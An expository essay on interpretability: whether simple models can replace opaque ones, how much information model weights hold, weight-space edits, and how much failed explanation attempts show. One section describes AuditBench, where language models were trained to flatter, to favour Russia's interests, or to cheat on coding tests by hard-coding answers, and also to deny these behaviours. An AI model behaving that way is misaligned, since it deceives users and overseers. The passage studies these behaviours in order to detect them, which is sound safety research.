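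Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. Another possible reason is that participants who could see the formula guessed the model's inflated prediction accurately and then stuck to that figure. Distraction is the better explanation, because in the fourth experiment seeing the formula still did harm unless participants got the warning, even though nobody had to guess the prediction. The third experiment's result fits a finding described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement.

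The experiments provide little evidence about how hard complex models are to explain, because even the "black box" was a linear regression with its formula hidden. They also involved only laypeople and apartment prices. They do show that seeing a model's workings can help people predict its output but make it harder for them to tell when a particular output is wrong. The researchers themselves used the formula to find errors. They noticed how much weight it gave to bathrooms and designed a test case the model would get wrong, which would have been harder with a model they could not read.

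### Jobs that no simple model can do

Rudin's case is strongest where the inputs already mean something to people, such as age or debt. In image recognition the inputs are pixels, and a rule about five pixels would explain nothing. Rudin's group therefore gave a neural network a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. The network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The comparisons are part of the actual calculation, so they describe that step faithfully, but the features being compared are computed by the earlier layers, which are those of an ordinary neural network.

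For large language models, nobody has found even a partial substitute of this kind that is simple throughout. A table of how often each word follows another is easy to explain and can produce text, but it can't hold a conversation or write a working program. The Rashomon argument doesn't help much here, because no known simple model performs well enough to belong to the Rashomon set. A language model is harder to explain than a three-rule list, but that doesn't show that its developers passed over a more transparent design. It also doesn't show whether every equally capable system would be as hard to explain.

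Comparing a language model with a simpler model is fair when somebody uses the language model for a narrow task. If a bank uses one to sort loan applications into "accept" and "refuse", the bank can test a rule list or an additive model on the same applications. The language model's other abilities, such as writing poetry, don't justify using it for this task. The simpler model must be readable in practice, though, and a linear model with thousands of inputs may not be.

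### How well people think they understand human decisions

For drafting letters or answering medical questions, the alternative to a language model is usually a person. Many people assume that they understand human decisions fairly well. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this assumption with a method in which researchers ask people to explain something in detail and see whether their confidence drops. The method comes from research on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

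About 1,200 people took part in three experiments. They read about a judge who assesses whether a prisoner will reoffend, a recruiter who evaluates video interviews, or a radiologist who looks for osteoarthritis in scans. Other participants read about an algorithm that does the same job. Half rated their understanding straight away, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the rest first had to explain how the person or algorithm reached a decision. The average ratings were:

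| Decision-maker | Without explaining first | After trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered the ratings for both, but much more for the humans. Most of the gap between the judge's and the algorithm's ratings disappeared. In the recruiter experiment, a gap of 0.8 points remained, so the illusion may not account for the whole difference.

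Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that other humans do it the same way. In a further experiment, 400 people rated how well they understood their own way of judging a prisoner's risk. These ratings correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for a judge, but only at 0.48 with their ratings for an algorithm. Another 400 people rated their understanding of a radiologist or an algorithm. When participants first wrote about how they differed from the radiologist, the illusion of understanding the radiologist shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. The same exercise made no significant difference for the algorithm.

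Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same kind of illusion about medical decisions. They ran five experiments with 2,699 people. A poster on an earlier stage of the research, Cadario (2020), describes one experiment in which participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer from scans. After they tried to explain it, the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. These drops are smaller than the ones Bonezzi and colleagues found, but the drop is again larger for the human.

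All these numbers measure how well people *feel* they understand, which can change without any change in what they know. Cadario and colleagues found that brief explanations made people feel they understood the algorithm better and made them more willing to use it. One explanation was a diagram of the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. The diagram leaves out how the algorithm measures similarity, which an engineer would most want to know. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm better, even if they never read the explanation.

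The experiments therefore undermine the common argument that machines must be harder to understand than people because they seem so. They don't show that human and machine decisions are equally opaque. To test whether they are, researchers would have to ask people to predict what a particular judge and a particular algorithm will decide, then compare how often the predictions are right for each.

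### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

If human decisions are often opaque too, it may seem unfair to demand explanations only from machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to oppose it:

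1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, that concern is mistaken.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what we want to know about a decision. A loan officer who refuses an application can give a reason at once and answer objections to it, although people's accounts of their own decisions can leave out biases they aren't aware of. A model cannot be relied on to do this. However, we can change only the postcode and run the model again, whereas an officer would soon recognise the file. The effect of the postcode is therefore easier to check with the model, but a justification that somebody will stand behind is easier to get from the officer.

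The second premise is open to doubt even where humans and machines are equally opaque. If judges explain their decisions badly, we could demand better explanations from them too. Wider use could also justify a stricter check on a program than on a person. A fault in a program that every branch of a bank uses can affect all the bank's applicants, while one loan officer's prejudice affects the people who come to that officer.

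In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They offer two arguments for it and identify two kinds of situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. This limited claim is compatible with part of what Zerilli and colleagues say. Demanding a complete explanation of every decision would be unreasonable for a person or a machine, since neither could give one. But a bank can meet a demand to know whether a postcode changed its model's result, even if it could never be sure whether one influenced its staff.

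A higher standard can also do harm. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that insisting on transparency could leave society worse off if an opaque algorithm is more accurate than the people it would replace. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a related position in medicine, whose supporters rank accuracy above explainability and want to judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. The strength of these arguments depends on the alternatives. Opacity may be worth accepting if a hospital has to choose between an accurate opaque model and less accurate doctors. But when a readable model is just as accurate, the fact that doctors are also opaque is no reason to choose the opaque model.

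## What the number of parameters shows

No readable model can yet do the general work of a large language model, and people often attribute this to size. They argue that a model with billions of parameters holds more than a human mind could take in, so nobody could ever understand it. Søgaard's argument from short-term memory is one version of this argument. Another comes from information theory and is partly correct.

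### How short an explanation can be

Engineers understand the code that trains a network far better than the network that results. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, connect this gap with compressibility. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. Nobody has reduced Go to a few rules, and any book of rules for playing it well leaves out others that matter.

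Information theory makes the idea exact. The description length of a function f is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language:

K(f) = length of the shortest program that computes f

Suppose someone explains a model so fully that a reader could follow the explanation mechanically and reproduce every output. The explanation is then itself a program for f, written in English instead of code, so

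length of a complete explanation ≥ K(f) − c

where c is a constant that allows for the difference between the two languages. Better tools cannot get around this limit, and for some functions the limit is high. There are 2ᵏ different files of k bits but fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so at least one file has no shorter description. Fewer than one file in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

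But trained weights are not chosen at random. The number of parameters only puts an upper limit on K(f), because the weights and a short program that runs them are one description of the model. A much shorter description may exist, and no general method can find the shortest one. The argument from size therefore needs evidence that the weights contain a lot of information that cannot be compressed.

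### What eight billion parameters can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for the limit by training small language models on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount it has memorised is

bits needed to state the data − bits needed to state the data with the model's help

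A thousand fair coin tosses take 1,000 bits to write down. If a model's predictions cut that to 300, the model has memorised 700 bits. The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the size of each weight added very little, so most of the bits in a weight file do not hold memorised data.

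At roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 28,800,000,000 bits = 3.6 gigabytes

If every byte were one character of plain text, that would be about 600 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 14 years to read them.

Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, from models that learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

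| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes | 14 years |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 2 gigabytes | 8 years |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.78 gigabytes | 3 years |

The highest figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the networks for which Morris and colleagues list capacities had between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, less than a thousandth of 8 billion. But even the lowest figure is equivalent to years of reading.

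These capacities are maximums, and a model trained on ordinary text can save space by learning patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more real text than it could memorise, it retained less about individual examples and began to generalise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sudden form of this change, which researchers call grokking. For a long time a network seems only to memorise its training examples, then it abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its description length typically falls at that point, although its number of parameters stays the same.

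Language models also have to store many facts that no pattern predicts. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. A network that reproduces millions of such details cannot have a short complete description, whatever its exact capacity. The argument from size is therefore right that nobody could read a complete explanation of a large language model in a reasonable time, let alone keep it in mind.

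### Long but readable

An encyclopedia has no short complete description either, but nobody calls it opaque, because a reader who wants to know about balloons can find the article and read a paragraph. The limit on complete explanations doesn't mean that the answer to a single question must be long, and neither does Demichelis's argument about maps. Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic about communicating a *working* model, one that the listener could use to recognise images or play Go, but a refused loan applicant doesn't need such a model.

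A network with a long description can still be easy to explain. When one of the networks that memorised random strings is full, its description is about as long as its capacity allows. Yet one sentence explains what it does: it completes the strings it saw in training and does no better than chance on any others.

This doesn't show that language models are readable. People can look things up in an encyclopedia because it has headings, alphabetical order and articles that make sense separately. An encrypted copy would contain the same facts and be just as long, but nobody without the key could look anything up. The encryption makes the copy opaque, not its length. To find out whether a network is more like the original encyclopedia or the encrypted copy, researchers have to look for short answers to particular questions and test them.

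A short description can be opaque too. Imagine a network that learns Go only by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Anyone with the training code, the random starting number and identical hardware could in principle recreate it exactly, so a few pages are enough to describe its millions of weights. Those pages don't explain any of its moves, since nobody can work out what the code will produce without running the training. Lillicrap and Kording write that Go has no known compact way of expressing the "instantaneous valuation of a position". The word "instantaneous" matters because a player can use a short rule during a game, but not a short program that takes weeks to run on a large computer.

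Compressing a network doesn't necessarily help people understand it. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand the compressed versions. They still think someone might find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks briefly, but they think it equally possible that someone will prove such networks impossible to understand.

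### Comparing models by their parameter counts

Parameter counts don't reliably rank models by how opaque they are. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a linear model with very many inputs. For example, a network with ten inputs, five hidden neurons and one output has 61 parameters. At ten seconds per multiplication, calculating one of its predictions by hand takes about nine minutes, compared with about 28 hours for a linear model with 10,000 inputs. But the effect of raising one input by 1 is easier to find in the linear model, where it equals that input's weight. In the network, the effect depends on the values of the other nine inputs.

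A count also treats every weight as if it carried separate information, although many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the output is a sum, which the exclusive-or network also passes through a final ReLU:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ)

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the order of the terms makes no difference, so moving a neuron to another position, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, does not change any output. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order n neurons. The exclusive-or network has two hidden neurons, so it has two orders. With several hidden layers, the total is the product of the number of orders in each layer. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits this result to work by Hecht-Nielsen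 in 1990 and Chen and colleagues in 1993.

ReLU networks also have a continuous kind of redundancy. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. In the exclusive-or network, the second neuron then becomes ReLU(10·x₁ + 10·x₂ − 10), and its outgoing weight changes from −2 to −0.2. The value −2 is therefore meaningful only in relation to the neuron's other weights.

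These redundancies shorten a network's description only slightly. A network that reads handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, has 199,210 parameters. Its hidden neurons can be ordered in more than 10⁷⁴⁹ equivalent ways, but specifying one of them takes only about 2,500 bits, or 0.04% of the file if each parameter takes 32 bits. Rescaling makes one parameter per hidden neuron redundant, 400 in all. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses both redundancies to tighten mathematical limits on how complex a network can be.

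Comparing models weight by weight is risky, because two copies of a network could look completely different in such a comparison and still give the same output for every input. Single neurons may also be the wrong parts to count, if networks store more features than they have neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

### Training in a few dimensions

A much larger saving can come from asking how many things training has to get right. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, start with a toy problem. It has 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of a hundred. The first group has to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. This imposes only ten conditions, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions without spoiling it. Ten is the problem's *intrinsic dimension*:

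number of parameters = intrinsic dimension + dimensions in which the solution can vary

For a real network, nobody can simply calculate this figure. Li and colleagues estimated it by restricting the training. They drew random starting weights and d random directions, each of which is a fixed list of changes to all the weights. Training could decide only how far to move in each direction:

weights = starting weights + z₁·direction₁ + … + z_d·direction_d

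They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy that ordinary training achieved. The digit-reading network with 199,210 parameters needed about 750 dimensions, or 0.4% of its parameter count. Among twenty networks of different sizes for the same task, the largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33, so the extra parameters mostly gave the solution more room to vary.

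The 90% threshold is lenient. When Li and colleagues required the networks to do as well as ordinary training, the number of dimensions needed varied widely and could come close to the full number of parameters. For some tasks, though, very few dimensions are enough even to match ordinary training. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to solve physics equations reached the same loss in ten random dimensions as with all their weights free, although training took longer.

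A network with a low intrinsic dimension has a short description. Li and colleagues could store the digit-reading network in 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793 by keeping the 750 numbers and the random seeds. But the short description doesn't make the network easier to understand, because each of the 750 numbers shifts all the network's weights together in a random direction, so no single number has a meaning that anyone could put into words.

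Researchers studying language models often measure how much they have to change a model that is already trained. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) accordingly defines a task's intrinsic dimension relative to a given model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 new numbers, which control fixed patterns of change to the frozen weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, again with 13 numbers, it reached only 83%.

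The size of this gain is uncertain, since the same paper lists the original model's GSM8K score as 88.2% in another comparison. The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 numbers were trained, and to 55.2% when all the weights were trained. Larger models generally needed fewer new numbers to get close to their best performance. But the 13 numbers, which fit into 26 bytes, describe only the difference between the original model and the trained one. They work only with the 7.6 billion frozen weights, which must already contain most of what the model uses to solve the problems.

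### Editing a few weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths by editing its weights, without any training (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 752,393,024 weights, according to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with the model Claude, so Astra changed about 120,000 of them.

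The edit made the model repeat itself less often, but didn't teach it any maths. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93% of the original model's answers hit the length limit without reaching a result, because the model tends to repeat the same few lines. After the edit, 33% did. Astra could not meaningfully improve the maths of another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself in this way.

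The correction can also be described briefly. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it pushes the model's activations along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Barry achieved the same effect with a standard optimisation method while changing an eighth as many weights. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have found the same solution.

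Other groups soon tried further edits on the same small model. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra search for a maths edit three separate times, and all three edits changed the same part of the same layer. In *Self-WSP* (2026), the model edited itself. One of its edits changed only 16 numbers, which set how quickly parts of one layer lose information about earlier text. The gains on MATH-500 bear little relation to the number of weights changed:

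| Edit | Values changed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-WSP* | 16 | 17.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, first search | 1,023 | 29.5 |
| Takehi and colleagues | About 120,000 | 40.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, second search | 1,037,572 | 5.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, third search | 1,981,083 | 27.3 |

Successes like these have been easier to find in weak models. Hu and colleagues also edited Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 97.7% of the MATH-500 problems, and got small gains at best. Astra kept the original weights in six of their sixteen searches across both models. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) tested the approach on a small model that handles images and text, and found that in three of four tasks the gains shrank on items not used to guide the search.

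There was therefore a short answer to why this model does so badly at maths, and a test confirmed it. It would have been wrong to infer from the model's 752 million weights that no such answer existed. But when the model solves a problem without getting stuck, it uses weights that Astra never touched, and the edit does little to explain them.

### Why a gas is easier to describe

Physicists routinely describe systems with far more parts than any network. A few litres of air contain about 10²³ molecules, and it would take six numbers to state the position and velocity of each. Yet the pressure follows a short law:

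pressure × volume = number of molecules × k × temperature

where k is a constant of nature. The law leaves out nearly everything about the individual molecules, but it remains accurate because their random differences cancel out. For N independent molecules, the relative size of the fluctuations is about 1/√N, which here is roughly three parts in a trillion. If this works for 10²³ molecules, it might seem that a few billion weights should be no obstacle.

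Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison fails for brains, because gas atoms are identical, interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. A similar objection applies to trained networks, because gradient descent adjusts each weight to suit the current values of all the others. If two molecules in a gas trade places, the pressure stays the same. Reordering the hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network was harmless only because each neuron kept its own weights. If someone swaps the two output weights, 1 and −2, without moving the neurons, the weighted sum is never positive, so the final ReLU turns it into 0 for every input. Replacing both weights with their average, −0.5, has the same effect.

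This objection rules out simple averaging, but a system can have a short description for other reasons. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers are enough to describe the activity of all the neurons at any moment, even though the neurons are not interchangeable. However, the network is linear and this simplicity is built into its connections, so the example doesn't show that language models are similar.

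Some properties of trained networks do follow a law like the gas laws. In the experiments with random strings, the number of bits a model could memorise rose roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, whichever strings the researchers drew. So the parameter count is good evidence of how much a model of a given type can memorise, but it doesn't show which facts the model has memorised or how it uses them.

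### Understanding the world with a model nobody understands

Scientists often want a model to help them understand a disease or a storm, and care less about the model itself. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to this, even for a model with millions of weights, is *link uncertainty* rather than complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain.

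Sullivan's main example is a model that anyone can understand. Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are segregated, and placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to stand for two groups of people. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though every coin would stay put with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind. The model has hardly any parameters besides that threshold. Yet at first it showed only how segregation *could* arise, because nobody had evidence that such preferences influence where real people live. Empirical tests in the early 1990s provided some evidence, and the model could then explain actual segregation, although it had not become any simpler.

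Sullivan adds that people can often ignore how a model calculates its results. A program can compute 7! = 5,040 in more than one way, and a climate scientist who uses the result doesn't need to know which one it used. Similarly, a network that predicts schizophrenia from medical records might help doctors understand the illness if independent evidence connected the patterns it relies on with the causes of the illness.

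Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, replies that scientists usually don't know whether the network contains an explanation. Researchers have trained networks to forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, using hardly any scientific knowledge of it. Suppose such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm came, forecasters need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and good reason to accept it. They must also be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what would have happened if the air had been drier. The prediction alone provides none of this. An explanation may be hidden in the weights, but forecasters can't accept or use it if they can't tell whether it is there.

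Opacity therefore matters more than Sullivan's examples suggest. In Schelling's case, everyone knew the proposed cause and lacked only evidence about real neighbourhoods. With the weather network, forecasters first have to find out what the proposed cause is. Beisbart agrees, though, that scientists can use networks to gather information for an explanation as part of a wider investigation. Without reading any weights, they could find, for example, that the network's storm warnings depend mainly on humidity near the ground, and then test this against weather records and the physics of storms.

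## What a failed attempt at explanation shows

Most evidence that trained models are opaque consists of failed attempts to explain them. Suppose forecasters study a weather network for months without finding out why it predicts storms. Either there is no explanation short enough for them to use, or there is one and they missed it. How much such a failure shows depends on how often the same people, with the same tools, find a usable explanation when one exists.

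### What one failure is worth

Suppose 100 of 200 behaviours of trained models have a short explanation, and a team picks one of the 200 at random. Its tool finds 30% of the explanations that exist and never reports one where there is none. Over all 200 behaviours, the tool would find 30 explanations and fail 170 times. A short explanation would exist in 70 of those 170 failures, so one failure lowers the probability that a short explanation exists only from 50% to 41%.

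A tool that finds 95% of the explanations would miss only 5, so it would fail 105 times. After a failure, the probability that a short explanation exists is then 5 in 105, or about 5%. The general rule is

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − success rate)

where the odds are the probability that a short explanation exists divided by the probability that it doesn't.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who was 90% sure that a short explanation existed should still be 86% sure after the weaker tool fails, and 31% sure after the stronger one does. Repeated failures add much evidence only if they are independent. If five tools each find 30% of explanations and their misses are independent, five failures lower a 50% probability to 14%. But if all five examine one neuron at a time, they will all miss any explanation that involves many neurons together, and the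 fifth failure adds little to the first.

Researchers cannot measure a tool's success rate on models that nobody understands, because when the tool finds no explanation, they cannot tell whether it missed one or there was none to find. They therefore test their tools on systems whose workings they already know.

### A chip that engineers understand

In the best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' standard methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. Others had already photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record every transistor and remove any of them. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", though they simulated only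 the start of each.

They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit work on numbers held in small stores called registers. Each of these modules consists of simpler circuits, which in turn consist of transistors. None of the methods led to this description:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
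| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one game | There is no "*Donkey Kong* transistor"; transistors do small steps of general tasks such as addition |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
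| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator does not influence the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Summarise all activity in six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

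These methods, used in this way, had a success rate of about zero at explaining how the chip computes, so under the rule above their failure leaves the odds roughly unchanged. A neuroscientist who had concluded from these results that the chip was opaque would have been wrong, since most computer science students learn how such a processor works.

A processor's designers gave it tidy modules, which training may not produce in a neural network. Jonas and Kording also think their experiment made one method, ablation, look worse than it is. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Ablation did work on the church pictures described earlier, where the researchers asked about one visible thing, the trees. A method's success rate therefore depends on the question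 and the experiment.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also build neural networks to carry out an algorithm they have chosen, so that they know the correct explanation in advance. A program called Tracr translates a short piece of code directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting networks are known to carry out the code, but most of their weights are zero and none of their features overlap, so a tool that works on them might fail on a trained network.

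Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain a known *circuit*, a set of parts that together do a job. During training, they ran a network on one input but replaced the activations of one part with those from a second input. They then adjusted the weights until the output changed as the known program's output would after the same swap. They also swapped the activations of parts meant to have no role, and penalised the network if its output changed. Without this penalty, the networks gave correct answers, but parts outside the intended circuit affected those answers.

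The researchers then ran five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison could not show which of the two was better, because it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand and that may have been incomplete. The new test may still have been unfair to the several methods that rely on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks to perfection.

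The networks are also tiny, and each does only one thing. Gupta and colleagues infer that a method that fails even on these networks won't give faithful results on large models. A method that passes could still fail on a large model.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates with much larger models. The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions always flatter the user, for example, while others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator, itself a language model, then questioned each version with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

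The last column below applies the rule from the start of this section. It assumes that a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that the investigator can tell when a guess is right.

| Tool | Models | Success rate | Probability of a hidden behaviour after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | All 56 | 35.5% | 39% |
| Best tool: a helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | All 56 | 58.0% | 30% |
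| The same best tool | Trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the weaker training against confessing | 86.6% | 12% |
| Average over all tools | Trained on example conversations, with the stronger training against confessing | 22.2% | 44% |

The same kind of failure can leave the probability at 12% or 44%, depending on the model's training. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which test model it most resembles.

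The investigator matters as much as the tool. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could have the model continue a text, it never did, and that tool became useful only when a helper model wrote the texts. In other runs, a tool turned up good evidence but the investigator didn't understand it. For example, some models had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large list. For these models, it found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. People may do better or worse than this investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective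 in one model.

The known answer can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them to test its own method. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues, using a different check, had found that each of their 56 main models showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained version did. If a behaviour hardly ever appears, an investigator who misses it may not be to blame, and the measured success rate will be too low.

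### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A success rate measured on planted behaviours can also be too high. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of returned numbers as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code's author had named the function's inputs "max" and "min", although the code doesn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

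The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and used them to test three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. A predictor, again a language model, was given a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to estimate whether the change would alter the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools still didn't help when the researchers tried two other predictors, varied the settings, or had a stronger model spend a night revising the instructions for each tool.

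All three tools had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier studies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Training a model to have one odd behaviour often leaves a trace in its activations, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the word "max". The tools often detected both the word and the mistake, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes activations in plain English, and its descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

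The test didn't allow the tools to change the model's activations, because that would have been too close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. Its results therefore don't apply to methods that work by intervening. The test also shows that a failed search can be weak evidence that a behaviour has no explanation. A language model could find the causes of these behaviours by editing prompts, for one or two dollars per investigation, but an engineer who had only the three tools might have called the same behaviours inexplicable.

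### Explanations that appear whatever the network has learned

So far, the calculation has assumed that a tool never reports an explanation where none exists. If it sometimes does, its successes become less informative. Suppose a method produces a convincing explanation in 90% of the cases where a real one exists and in 85% of the cases where none does. Among the 200 behaviours above, it would succeed 90 times rightly and 85 times wrongly. After a success, the probability that there is a real explanation is then 90 in 175, or 51%, hardly more than before anyone looked. The rule is

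odds after a success = odds before × (success rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The easiest way to estimate the false alarm rate is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for several heatmap methods. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize their examples, and compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

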